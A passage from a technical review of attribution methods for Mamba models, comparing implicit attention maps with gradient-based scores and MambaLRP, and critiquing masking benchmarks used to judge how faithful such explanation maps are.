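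ToCo is a purpose-built method that trains in several phases, with extra objectives to improve the initial maps. Wolf and colleagues find it surprising that Mamba-Attribution comes so close to ToCo without any such training.

These figures aren't comparable with the 62.51 on ImageNet-Segmentation, because here a mask must also have the right class label and the mean covers all the classes plus the background. The experiment is weaker evidence for Mamba-Attribution than the 16-point lead over class activation maps suggests, because the two rows differ in both the model and the kind of map. Testing class activation maps on ViM-small, or Transformer-Attribution on DeiT-small, would show which of the two made the difference. There is no S6-only score, so the result isn't evidence for one choice of matrix over another.

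Scores vary widely between classes. Mamba-Attribution beats even ToCo on six classes, including aeroplanes, where its IoU is 77 against ToCo's 56. On dogs it scores 21, while class activation maps score 55 and ToCo 71. A map that covered only the dog's face could score that low, and it might accurately show how the classifier recognises dogs. A segmentation model trained on such maps would still learn to leave out the rest of the dog.

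## Comparing with gradient times input and relevance propagation

Most of the scores so far compare implicit attention maps with one another or with a transformer's attention maps. Neither comparison shows whether someone with a Mamba classifier needs attention matrices. The gradient of the class score takes less computation, and any deep learning library can compute it in one backward pass without special knowledge of the model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested both approaches on the same Mamba models, along with MambaLRP, which corrects the gradient where Mamba's design distorts it.

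### What a gradient map measures

Gradient times input gives input $x_i$ the score

$$R_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

where $f$ is the logit of the class in question. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, so the token's score is the sum over that list.

For a linear function, gradient times input scores are easy to interpret because they add up to the output. If $f = 2x_1 + 3x_2$ and the inputs are 1 and 2, the scores are 2 and 6, and the output is 8. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) makes this a requirement at every layer, called conservation. The total relevance of a layer's inputs must equal the total relevance of its outputs.

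Gradient times input can violate the requirement when a function multiplies two factors that both depend on the input. For example, $f = (2x)(3x)$ equals 6 at $x = 1$, but its gradient there is 12, so gradient times input gives a score of 12. The score is twice the output because each factor gets full credit for the product.

Two popular variants average the gradient over several points. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the resulting gradients. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as an input of all zeros, to the real input, then multiplies the average by the distance between them. In the example, the average gradient between 0 and 1 is 6, so integrated gradients gives the right total. With enough points on the line, its scores add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for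 the baseline. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use 30 samples for each variant, so both take about 30 times as much computation as a single gradient.

### Where Mamba breaks conservation

Mamba also multiplies two terms that depend on the input, the gate and the recurrent step's output. If each is proportional to the input, gradient times input counts the block's output twice.

A masking test uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score would not change its result. But each block has a skip connection, so different contributions can pass through different numbers of gates, and a contribution that passes through $k$ gates is multiplied by $2^k$. If one patch contributes 3 through a single gate and another contributes 1 through three gates, their scores are 6 and 8, and the less important patch ranks first.

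The SiLU activation, $y = x\,\sigma(x)$, adds an error of its own. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues derive

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,x = \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,y + \frac{\partial f}{\partial y}\,\sigma'(x)\,x^2$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the sigmoid. Conservation would need the last term to be zero. Take $f = y$. At $x = 2$ the activation's output is 1.76, but gradient times input gives 2.18. At $x = -2$ the output is −0.24 and the score is +0.18, so an input that lowers the class score appears to raise it.

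The recurrent step is difficult because its weights depend on the input. Suppose the memory holds 4 when a token with $x = 1$ arrives. The model retains a fraction $2^{-x}$ of the memory, here one half, and adds $x$, so the new state is $0.5 \times 4 + 1 = 3$. The gradient with respect to $x$ is the sum of 1, for what the token adds, and −1.39, for the memory that a slightly larger $x$ would erase. Multiplying this gradient by $x = 1$ gives the token a score of −0.39. The old memory's score is 2, so the scores add up to 1.61 instead of the new state's value of 3.

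Normalisation layers cause a problem for gradient times input in Mamba and other models. They divide a token's vector by its size, so doubling the vector leaves the output unchanged, and the scores sum to zero. Suppose the vector has two entries, 3 and 4, contributed by different words, and the output is their sum divided by the vector's length of 5. The words contribute 0.6 and 0.8, but their scores are 0.096 and −0.096, so the word with the larger contribution gets the negative score.

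### MambaLRP's three rules

MambaLRP keeps the gradient calculation but tells the software to treat certain quantities as constants. In the equations below, square brackets mark these quantities:

$$y = x\,[\sigma(x)]$$

$$h_t = [\bar{A}_t]\,h_{t-1} + [\bar{B}_t]\,x_t, \qquad y_t = [C_t]\,h_t$$

$$y = \tfrac{1}{2}\, z_A z_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z_A z_B]$$

The first line is the rule for SiLU, the second is for the recurrence, and the third is for the gate. Here $z_A$ is the recurrent step's output and $z_B$ is the gate. In PyTorch, each bracket is a call to `detach()`, which stops gradients from flowing through a value. The brackets change only the backward pass, so the prediction stays the same. Gradient times input on this modified model gives the MambaLRP scores.

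The rules correct the totals in the examples. The score for SiLU becomes 1.76 at $x = 2$ and −0.24 at $x = -2$. In the recurrence, the token scores 1 and the old memory scores 2, for a total of 3. For $f = (2x)(3x)$, the gate rule halves the gradient from 12 to 6, so the score is 6. For normalisation, MambaLRP follows the 2022 paper by the Tel Aviv and Berlin researchers and treats the size of the vector as a constant, so the two words score 0.6 and 0.8.

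Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked conservation on real inputs by plotting the model's output against the sum of the scores, for a 130-million-parameter Mamba on SST-2 and for ViM-small on ImageNet. Gradient times input severely violates conservation. MambaLRP comes much closer to satisfying it, and the researchers attribute the remaining error to bias terms, which are constants that a layer adds regardless of its input, so they don't belong to any input.

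Conservation is a weak requirement, though, because a method that divided the output equally among all the words would meet it exactly. Integrated gradients also has a guaranteed total, but its maps are much worse than MambaLRP's in the benchmark.

Conservation also doesn't determine which rule to use for the gate. The half rule and treating the gate as a constant both conserve relevance, but they divide it differently. If $f = (2x_1)(3x_2)$ and both inputs are 1, the half rule gives each input a score of 3, while treating the second factor as a constant gives $x_1$ a score of 6 and $x_2$ a score of 0.

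The half rule can give different scores for the same function depending on how a programmer writes it. For example, suppose the code computes the product of 1, 2 and 3. If it multiplies the first two numbers first, repeated halving gives the three numbers scores of 1.5, 1.5 and 3. If it multiplies the last two first, the scores are 3, 1.5 and 1.5.

Freezing the recurrence causes a more serious problem, because it ignores the token's effect on how much memory the model keeps. In the example with the memory of 4, setting the token's input to zero would leave the whole memory in place, so the state would rise from 3 to 4. Removing the token raises the output by 1, yet MambaLRP gives the token a score of +1, as if it had raised the output. Plain gradient times input gives −0.39, which has the correct sign. Measuring importance by removing one input at a time is known as leave-one-out. In *When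 LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe leave-one-out as intuitive but say it takes too much computation to be practical, and they consider LRP's theoretical soundness in modern transformers largely unexamined.

### The matrix behind both methods

Implicit attention has the same blind spot, because it also holds the recurrence weights fixed. Once $\bar{A}$, $\bar{B}$ and $C$ are constants, unrolling the recurrence gives $y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \tilde{\alpha}_{i,j}\, x_j$, where the fixed weights $\tilde{\alpha}_{i,j}$ are the entries of the S6-only matrix of Ali and colleagues. MambaLRP never writes this matrix out, but its backward pass multiplies by it. The relevance of token $j$ at the input of the recurrent step is

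$$R(x_j) = \sum_{i \ge j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_i}\, \tilde{\alpha}_{i,j}\, x_j$$

Summing this over all tokens gives the total relevance of the outputs, $\sum_i y_i \, \partial f / \partial y_i$, so the step conserves relevance.

The three-token example used to construct the matrix shows the difference between the two methods. The last row of the matrix was (0.4, 1.6, 1.0), the inputs were 3, 1 and 2, and the output was 4.8. MambaLRP starts with a relevance of 4.8 at the final state and works backwards. Token 3 added 2.0 to that state, so it receives 2.0, and the remaining 2.8 goes to the previous state. That state was 3.5, with 2 from token 2 and 1.5 from token 1, so the 2.8 is split in the same proportion, 1.6 to token 2 and 1.2 to token 1. Each token's relevance equals its weight times its input, so token 3 ranks first even though token 2 has a larger weight.

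Using the input values is one of several ways in which MambaLRP differs from Mamba-Attribution, the class-specific attention map:

| | Mamba-Attribution | MambaLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the recurrence | fixed | fixed |
| Input values | left out | multiplied in |
| Channels | averaged in every layer | kept separate |
| Negative values | set to zero in every layer | kept |
| Gate | affects the gradient; also a fixed factor in the full-layer matrix | receives half the relevance |

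Weights of opposite sign can cancel in Mamba-Attribution's average even though the method also uses gradients. Suppose a patch has weights of 1 and −1 in two channels, the gradients are also 1 and −1, and the patch's input is 1 in both. The patch then raises the class score by 1 through each channel. MambaLRP gives it a total of 2. Mamba-Attribution gives it zero, because it multiplies an average gradient of zero by an average weight of zero.

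The full-layer matrix of Wolf and colleagues is even closer to MambaLRP. It includes the convolution and holds the sigmoid inside SiLU constant, which is exactly the SiLU rule. However, it also holds the gate constant, the alternative that MambaLRP rejects, and so assigns no relevance to the token that produced the gate.

In the three-token example, suppose the gate equals 1 and depends only on token 3. Treating the gate as a constant leaves the scores at 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The half rule keeps half of each score in the recurrent branch and sends the other half, 2.4 in total, through the gate to token 3, so the scores become 0.6, 0.8 and 3.4. In every block, the half rule therefore shifts relevance towards the token whose output the model is computing.

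### The benchmark

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues scored the maps by the perturbation gap, masking inputs in both directions from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They tracked the logit of the class that the model predicted, whereas the Tel Aviv group tracked accuracy for its image maps. A gap of 4.7 therefore means that the predicted class's logit is on average 4.7 higher when the least relevant pixels are masked first than when the most relevant ones are.

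Tracking the logit is less coarse than tracking top-1 accuracy, and the test also works for wrong predictions because it never uses the true label. But a logit by itself gives little information about the decision. If masking lowers every class's logit by 3, the curve falls by 3 even though the model's probabilities don't change.

The image model was ViM-small on ImageNet. For text, Mamba models with 130 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters were fine-tuned in all layers, not just the last ones, on four datasets: SST-2, which consists of film reviews; Medical BIOS, with about 10,000 short biographies from five medical occupations; SNLI, with 570,000 sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies, contradicts or leaves open the second; and Emotion, with 20,000 tweets in six categories. The models' accuracies range from 89% to 94%.

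"Plain LRP" in the table below uses the constant-size rule for normalisation and basic LRP in the linear and convolution layers, but none of the three Mamba rules. The table includes four of the twelve text columns. The best five methods rank in the same order on Medical BIOS as on ImageNet, but the order differs in the other three columns.

| Method | ImageNet, ViM-small | SST-2, 130M | SST-2, 2.8B | Medical BIOS, 2.8B | Emotion, 2.8B |
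|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.001 | −0.012 | 0.007 | −0.037 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | −0.018 | 0.078 | −0.043 | −1.434 | −1.533 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.209 | 1.377 | −0.675 | −1.908 | −4.228 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.217 | 0.857 | 0.322 | 1.937 | 4.314 |
| Attention rollout | 2.427 | 0.657 | 0.452 | 2.241 | 0.530 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 2.676 | 1.190 | 0.341 | 5.326 | 3.849 |
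| Plain LRP | 2.548 | 0.877 | 0.820 | 5.305 | 5.094 |
| MambaLRP | 4.715 | 1.978 | 1.157 | 7.083 | 5.637 |

MambaLRP has the highest score in all 13 combinations of model and dataset. On ImageNet, its gap is 76% larger than that of the runner-up, Mamba-Attribution. Its lead is smaller on Emotion with the 1.4-billion-parameter model, where it scores 5.397 and plain LRP scores 5.199.

Mamba-Attribution beats gradient times input in every case and integrated gradients in 12 of the 13, so attention matrices contribute something that a simple gradient misses. The rollout results are weaker evidence for this. On text, rollout beats integrated gradients in six cases and loses in six, which doesn't support the general claim by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues that attention-based methods outperform purely gradient-based ones.

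The table also shows how much of the failure of gradient times input comes from normalisation, at least on images. As described, plain LRP differs from gradient times input mainly in its rule for the normalisation layers. That change raises the ImageNet score from −0.018 to 2.548, close to Mamba-Attribution's. The Mamba-specific rules add another 2.2.

MambaLRP is also fast. On Medical BIOS with the smallest model, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured 0.43 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.76 for gradient times input, 2.7 for Mamba-Attribution and about 23 for integrated gradients. With Mamba's optimised GPU code, MambaLRP takes 0.03 seconds. It requires access to the model's gradients, so it cannot explain models available only through a commercial interface.

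### Scores below random

A poor map should score about as well as a random ranking, which has an expected gap of zero. SmoothGrad scores far below that on the larger language models. Its gap is positive on every dataset for the 130-million-parameter model but negative on every dataset for both larger models, falling to −4.228 on Emotion. A negative gap means that masking the words SmoothGrad ranks highest leaves the predicted class with a higher logit than masking the words it ranks lowest.

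So these maps contain a lot of information, but in the wrong order. Reversing a ranking swaps the two masking curves, so the reversed SmoothGrad map would score +4.228 on Emotion, better than Mamba-Attribution and almost as well as integrated gradients. This doesn't help in practice, because a user would first have to run the masking test to learn that the map needs reversing.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues attribute the low scores of gradient times input to noise. Noise explains scores near zero, such as its −0.018 on ImageNet, but random errors shouldn't repeatedly rank the important words last. The normalisation example suggests a better explanation, because there the arithmetic of the gradient gave the word with the larger contribution a lower score. Negative inputs to SiLU can also flip a sign. Neither effect explains why SmoothGrad's scores turn negative only in the larger models.

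SmoothGrad's noise level may be partly responsible. The benchmark uses 0.15 for every model, based on the recommendation in the original SmoothGrad paper. If the larger models represent words with smaller numbers, the same noise would distort their inputs more. Testing several noise levels on each model would show whether the method or this setting causes the problem.

A few entries in the results table also look doubtful. On SST-2 with the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the random order and gradient times input both score exactly −0.106, although no other random score is more than 0.044 from zero. On Emotion with the smallest model, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients both score exactly 1.808. These could be coincidences or copying errors, but neither match affects MambaLRP's ranking.

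### Which rule matters

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed one rule at a time and repeated the test on ImageNet and on SST-2 with the smallest model. In a separate experiment, they replaced the half rule with a constant gate.

| Version | SST-2 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three rules | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU rule | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the gate rule | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| With a constant gate | 1.577 | 3.592 |
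| Without the recurrence rule | 0.577 | 0.144 |

The SiLU rule makes a difference of about 2%. Using a different test, Wolf and colleagues also found that the activation hardly mattered in their matrices. Removing the recurrence rule has by far the largest effect, leaving only 3% of the ImageNet score and 29% of the SST-2 score.

This is surprising, given the example where freezing the recurrence gave a token the wrong sign. Masking a patch changes how much memory the model retains, so a map that includes this effect should predict the result better. One explanation is that the gradient describes only very small changes, and masking is a large one. The retained fraction is an exponential, whose slope at one point can be a poor guide to its value further away, and these slopes combine over many tokens and 24 layers. Omitting the effect may therefore do less damage than estimating it badly.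 The benchmark supports freezing as a practical choice but doesn't show that a token's influence on forgetting is unimportant.

The ablation probably overstates what the recurrence rule contributes. Plain LRP also lacks this rule, yet it scores 2.548 on ImageNet and 0.877 on SST-2, well above the version that lacks only the recurrence rule. Removing one rule lowers the scores more than leaving out all three. The other two rules may interact badly without the third, or the two versions may differ in some other detail of their code. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues don't comment on the discrepancy. They also freeze $\bar{A}$, $\bar{B}$ and $C$ together, so the ablation can't separate the effects of freezing the model's forgetting ($\bar{A}$), writing ($\bar{B}$) and reading ($C$).

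The gate results show that conserving relevance does not guarantee a faithful explanation. Freezing the gate conserves relevance but scores worse than using no gate rule, which doubles the relevance at every gate. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues prefer the half rule because it keeps the direction of the original gradient. Faithfulness evidently depends on which inputs receive the relevance as well as on whether the total is right.

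The full-layer matrix treats the gate as a constant. Wolf and colleagues found that including the gate this way gave better maps than leaving it out, but they didn't test a version that gives credit to the token behind the gate. Treating the gate as a constant lowers MambaLRP's ImageNet score by 24%, so the full-layer map might also improve if it passed relevance to the gate.

### How fair the comparison is

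The benchmark's main weakness is that its attention maps use the S6-only matrix. In the test by Wolf and colleagues, switching to the full-layer matrix raised Mamba-Attribution's perturbation gap on ViM-small from 23.0 to 40.0, an increase of 74%. MambaLRP's lead over the S6-only version is 76%. We can't infer from these percentages that the full-layer map would match MambaLRP, because one test measures accuracy and the other measures logits. But a stronger version of implicit attention existed, and the improvement was large enough that MambaLRP's lead over S6-only maps can't be taken as a lead over implicit attention in general.

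Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite the full-layer paper but don't include its maps, and Wolf and colleagues don't include MambaLRP in their main experiments. Ali and colleagues reported better agreement with object outlines than MambaLRP, but that test measured plausibility, not faithfulness. A direct comparison would need only ViM-small, the two sets of code and one masking script that records both accuracy and the logit.

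The implementations of the attention baselines also leave some doubt. For images, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues ran the original code, which appears to store a single row per channel and so miss indirect routes through other patches. The scores for rollout and Mamba-Attribution may therefore reflect that code rather than the published formulas. For text, no code was available, so they reasonably wrote their own version, but the published formula for Mamba-Attribution leaves several choices open. The Tel Aviv papers scored their text maps on other datasets, so there are no published values to check the new version against.

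The metric also somewhat favours MambaLRP. LRP divides up the logit of one class, and the benchmark tracks that same logit, whereas rollout produces the same map for every class. Signed scores also help, because masking evidence against the predicted class raises its logit.

The review "Slow start but brilliant ending" shows the effect. The logit for "positive" was 1.6 for the full review and 2.6 without "slow" and "start". In the negative test, a map that ranks these two words lowest has an area of 1.92 under the logit curve, while a map that ranks "slow" second, because the model does use it, has an area of 1.46. Mamba-Attribution has no negative scores that would put "slow" last. This is a limitation of attention maps for users who want to know which words supported the prediction, but the test penalises a correct map if they want to know which words the model used.

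A smaller concern is that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tuned LRP for ViM-small using the same score that they report in the benchmark. They compared eight combinations of two LRP rules for the linear and convolution layers. The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to each input's contribution. The gamma rule first increases the contributions that agree in sign with the output, here by 25%, to limit the effect of large contributions that cancel. Suppose two inputs contribute 5 and −4 to an output of 1 that has a relevance of 1. The basic rule gives them relevances of 5 and −4. The gamma rule raises the 5 to 6.25 and rescales the total to 1, so they get 2.8 and −1.8.

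Applying the gamma rule only to the convolution layers gave the best score, 4.715, while using the basic rule everywhere gave 4.684. Even the worst of the eight combinations scored 4.196, far above every competing method. The choice of gate rule was also supported by results on the same metric, but the version with a constant gate would still have come first on both datasets in the ablation. Selecting rules on the reported metric is bad practice in principle, and tuning on separate images would have avoided the objection, but the selection can't account for the ranking here.

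The results have no error bars, and each comes from a single trained model. This matters little for the large leads on ImageNet and Medical BIOS, but it leaves the narrow lead on Emotion uncertain.

### Relevance propagation for RWKV

The benchmark contains no RWKV model. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues write that their rules apply to other models with similar components, including RWKV, but they don't derive or test a version for it.

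Part of the method carries over easily to RWKV. Treating the weights in RWKV's weighted average as constants turns the operator into a fixed matrix, the same one that Wolf and colleagues write out, and the contributions add up to the operator's output. As in Mamba, this ignores part of a token's effect. A token with a large key reduces the weights of all the others, but its score does not include this effect because the weights are treated as constants.

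The gate needs more care. Mamba's gate uses SiLU, and the SiLU rule makes it proportional to its input, so the gradient counts the product exactly twice and halving it restores the total. RWKV's gate is a plain sigmoid, $y = \sigma(r)\,v$, where $v$ is the weighted average and $r$ depends on the current token and the one before it. Gradient times input gives the two factors a combined score of

$$\sigma(r)\,v + r\,\sigma'(r)\,v$$

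At $r = 0$ the second term vanishes and the total is already correct, so halving it would lose half the relevance. At $r = 2$ the total is 24% too high, and at $r = -2$ it has the wrong sign, so no single correction factor works for all three values.

Treating the gate as a constant would solve this, and it matches the matrix that Wolf and colleagues use for RWKV. On Mamba, however, the constant gate scored clearly worse than the half rule. Another option is to assign half the relevance to the gate and pass it through the sigmoid unchanged. This conserves the total at the sigmoid, but dividing that share among the inputs to $r$ becomes unstable when $r$ is close to zero. Both versions are simple enough to compare in a masking test. The test could also include plain gradient times input and integrated gradients, since the only reported comparisons for the RWKV map so far are with a random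 order and the same map without its gate.

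## Checking whether the test itself produced the score

A masking test alters the input and counts the resulting drop in performance as evidence that the map is faithful. But performance also drops because the model wasn't trained on masked inputs, and because masking one token changes how Mamba processes the others. A ranking can even score well by following a pattern unrelated to the particular image, such as distance from the centre. A few extra runs of the same script reveal most of these problems.

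### Damage from the mask itself

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much damage masking does by itself. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value reduced the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, from 76.68% to 0.5%. New copies trained from scratch on images masked in the same way reached 63.53%. So the remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the information needed to identify the object, and the original network failed mainly because it had never learned to ignore the constant value.

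Masking scattered single pixels is probably close to the worst case, since it breaks up every texture in the picture. ViM-small's maps come from a 14 by 14 grid, so masking based on them covers larger connected areas and may do less damage, though the published image scores don't show how much less.

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is called RemOve And Retrain (ROAR). For each explanation method, the tester maps the importance of each pixel in every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls faster than it does when random pixels are replaced, the map has found information that the network can't recover from the rest of the picture. They tested 18 methods on three datasets, removing five different shares of the pixels and training five networks for each share, 1,350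 networks in all. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and a third basic method did no better than random pixels. SmoothGrad did even worse, but a version that squares the gradients before averaging them clearly beat random pixels.

An artificial dataset of 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label, illustrates the case for retraining. A deliberately wrong ranking puts those four last. Without retraining, accuracy drops soon after masking starts, so the wrong ranking looks accurate. With retraining, accuracy holds until all 12 uninformative features have been masked.

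The same example also shows a drawback of retraining. All 16 features share a common source of noise, and a linear model can use the 12 "useless" ones to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model's output then depends on all 16 features, so it fails without the 12, and a faithful map should give them some relevance. The retrained model still works without them because it can cancel the noise using only the four informative features. ROAR therefore measures which inputs hold information about the label that is hard to find elsewhere, and these can differ from the inputs the original model used.

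Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the maps explain. They also warn that when several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed, so they test removing different fractions of the pixels.

Neither the Tel Aviv nor the Berlin group retrained its models on masked inputs. For three kinds of map and two kinds of matrix, ROAR with the same settings would take 150 training runs of ViM-small, plus six maps for each of the 1.3 million training images. A compromise that needs less compute would be to fine-tune ViM-small once on randomly masked images, then draw and score all the maps on the fine-tuned model. The scores would apply to the fine-tuned model, not the original, but masked images would no longer be outside its training data.

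### The filling and the order

Retraining can also distort the score, because the shape of the removed area can reveal the correct class, a problem Yao Rong and colleagues analysed in 2022. If a map outlines a bird perfectly, the retrained network can recognise the bird from the shape of the hole. Accuracy then stays high, and the map scores poorly because its outline is precise.

Their alternative, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes missing pixels hard to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal one 1/12. Where the neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves for all the missing values together as a system of linear equations. Rong and colleagues found that using ROAD made different versions of the masking test agree better on which methods were best. ROAD also works without retraining,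 which reduces computation by up to 99%.

This suits images better than text, because words like "slow" and "but" can't be averaged. Even for images, no filling is neutral. Cohen and colleagues masked randomly drawn pixels by deleting them, blurring them or replacing them with the channel average, and all three methods could push a ResNet or a vision transformer towards predictions unrelated to the image. The blurred patches that Ali and colleagues suggested for Mamba would make a useful second test, but they wouldn't rule out the possibility that the test itself produced the score.

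The value used to fill masked pixels can also change which explanation method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an earlier study in which the ranking of six methods depended on this value. The Mamba studies may use different fills. The Tel Aviv group blacks pixels out, while Rezaei Jafari and colleagues set them to zero and normalise their images. If they mask after normalising, zero corresponds to ImageNet's average colour, a mid-grey.

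Stefan Blücher and colleagues compared 40 fillings in 2024, from plain colours to elaborate inpainting. Rankings of methods contradicted one another across fillings and between the two masking orders. The contradictions largely disappeared when they used the perturbation gap, which combines both orders.

A hypothetical example suggests why this helps. Suppose the highest possible area is 64. With a harsh filling, a random order has an area of 10, so a good map can lower the positive area by at most 10 but raise the negative area by up to 54. With a mild filling, a random order has an area of 50, so a good map can lower the positive area by up to 50 but raise the negative area by at most 14. Each test alone leaves little room to show improvement under one of the fillings, while the gap between the two areas can grow by up to 64 under either.

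Even when the orders are combined, the masked inputs still differ from the model's training data. Forty fillings can also produce the same wrong ranking if they all give higher scores for the same irrelevant property.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) makes a related objection. If a model stays confident when only the top-ranked pixels remain, those pixels are sufficient for the fill, masking method and step sizes used, but the model may reach its answer by a different internal route than it took for the intact image. To study this, the paper optimises maps directly for the score and then examines the hidden computation behind the result.

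*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) also presents a method that optimises the areas under the curves. The paper tests with two kinds of masking because scores are sensitive to such settings. When a method is optimised for a score, that score is no longer independent evidence for the method, at least under the same settings.

A method can also score well without any tuning because its design matches the test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) discusses Value Zeroing, which rates an input by zeroing it and measuring the effect. In theory, this method should be the upper bound in a masking test that tracks the prediction's probability, because the method and the test do nearly the same thing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method whose scores are designed to add up to the output trivially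 passes a test of whether they do. MambaLRP's conservation plots test this property.

### Smoothness without information

The convolution in the full-layer matrix smooths the maps, which could improve their scores even if they are no more faithful. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) show in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that this can happen in ROAR. They removed half of every image at random from CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, and retrained the network. Accuracy was 71% when they removed scattered pixels and 28% when they removed a single rectangle of the same total size. ROAR treats lower accuracy as evidence of a better explanation, so the rectangle would score far better even though neither choice uses the model.

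They then filtered real explanation maps without using the model or the image. Such a filter can't add information about the model, so it shouldn't improve the score in a fair test. But a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, and a filter that spreads each local maximum improved it in 74. The same filters improved the ROAD score in 78 and 76 comparisons, respectively.

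A map can lose all its information about the model it explains and still get a better score. Suppose an image has two pixels, the label equals the first pixel, and the map marks the first or second pixel depending on the model. A filter that makes every map mark the first pixel removes the information about the model. But masking the marked pixel now always removes the pixel that determines the label, so the score improves.

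The lesson applies less directly to Mamba, because nobody retrained ViM-small. Without retraining, scattered masks do more damage by making the input unfamiliar, while connected masks remove more of the object, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger. The maps are also already smooth because they are interpolated. In Song and colleagues' experiments, filtering had no consistent effect on Grad-CAM, whose maps also come from a coarse grid. Scoring blurred S6-only maps in both orders would answer the question for ViM-small.

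### Masking changes the matrix

Masking a token also changes the implicit attention matrix, and in a recurrent model the change can be drastic.

In this example, a memory holds a single number and follows $h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t$. The inputs are $x = (4, 1, 1)$, the entry strengths are $b = (1, 0.1, 1)$, and the output is the final state. Token 2 erases the existing memory ($a_2 = 0$), and token 3 keeps all of it ($a_3 = 1$). The state is 4 after the first token, 0.1 after the second and 1.1 after the third. The last row of the matrix is (0, 0.1, 1), which makes token 2 look almost irrelevant.

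Replacing token 2 with a neutral token that adds nothing and erases nothing ($x_2 = 0$, $a_2 = 1$) raises the output from 1.1 to 5. According to the original matrix, removing token 2 should have lowered the output by 0.1. The output rose instead because token 1's weight went from 0 to 1, which added 4.

Whether a masking test catches this depends on the order. The map ranks token 3 first, then token 2, then token 1:

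| Tokens replaced | Output, most relevant first | Output, least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 (token 3) | 1.1 (token 1) |
| 2 | 4.0 (tokens 3 and 2) | 1.0 (tokens 1 and 2) |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The positive curve shows the problem, because the output rises from 0.1 to 4.0 when token 2 is removed. The negative curve doesn't show it, because token 1 is removed first and removing token 2 can then no longer restore token 1's contribution. The curve therefore looks like that of an excellent map. This is likely to happen in general, since an erased token has a weight near zero and usually ranks below the token that erased it.

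The Tel Aviv group's two text tests, activation and pruning, use the same inputs as the negative order, so they would not detect the problem either. The group's good scores on these tests therefore don't show that Mamba's maps account for forgetting. The Berlin group masks text in both orders, so its benchmark could in principle detect such cases.

The test detects the problem, but the map's score depends heavily on a token that had no influence on the original output. In the example, the positive area is 1.55 and the negative area is 0.88, so the gap is −0.67, which is worse than chance. If token 1 had been −4 instead of 4, the original output and the map would be exactly the same, but the positive curve would drop to −4 at the second step and the gap would be +2.0.

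Two checks show this more clearly than an area does. The first is to replace each token alone, which changes the output in the example by 0, +3.9 and −1.0. Token 2 has by far the largest effect and would top a list of tokens whose effect greatly exceeds their weight. The second check is to run each masked input twice, once normally and once with the retained fractions, entry strengths and readout copied from the original input. Replacing token 2 gives 5 in the normal run and 1.0 with the copied values. The difference is the part of the effect that comes from a changed matrix.

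How often real Mamba models behave this way has to be measured. The example is somewhat unlikely in Mamba because one step size controls both forgetting and writing. With $A = -1$, retaining only 1% of the memory takes a step size of 4.6, and the same step size multiplies the token's entry strength. For $b_2 = 0.1$, the projection $B$ would have to be as small as 0.02. Tokens that erase a lot will therefore often have large weights, unless $B$ is small or the weights cancel in the average over channels.

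*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025), which also combines both masking orders, hides a token in a transformer by blocking all later positions from attending to it, which is cleaner than replacing or deleting the token. Recurrent models don't have this option, so the tester still has to choose between replacement and deletion.

In the RWKV version that Wolf and colleagues tested, the decay is a learned constant, so no token can erase the memory. A token still affects the weights of the others through the weighted average, but its own weight limits the effect. If token $j$ has weight $w_j$ and value $v_j$, and the other tokens have a weighted average of $m$, then removing $j$ while the others keep their positions changes the average by

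$$w_j \,(m - v_j)$$

A token with a weight of 0.02 can thus move the average by only 2% of the difference between its value and the average value of the other tokens. This holds within one channel of one layer, before the gate and the token shift. In RWKV-6 and later versions, the decay depends on the input, so the problem can recur.

### Position in place of content

Patches near Vision Mamba's CLS token tend to influence it more, so Ali and colleagues suggest that a global CLS token with no place in the sequence might be better. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. They had the smallest Mamba model continue 127 long documents of up to 8,192 tokens and located the ten tokens most relevant to each new word. Many were among the last few tokens, though some were scattered across the whole document.

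If the models really depend more on these positions, a ranking by position alone would also score well, and part of a map's score would tell us nothing about the particular image or text. Three controls help to separate position from content:

- **Random:** shuffle the patch scores of each map, then interpolate as usual. This keeps the grain of the masks similar, which shuffling single pixels would not.
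- **Position-only:** average the maps of many other images and use that one ranking for every image. For text, rank the tokens from last to first.
- **Centre-only:** rank pixels by their distance from the centre of the image, without running the model.

The last two differ more than one might expect, even when the CLS token is in the middle of the sequence. The patches run row by row, so the CLS token falls between the patch at the right edge of the seventh row and the patch at the left edge of the eighth. The patches in the centre of the picture are seven or eight steps from it.

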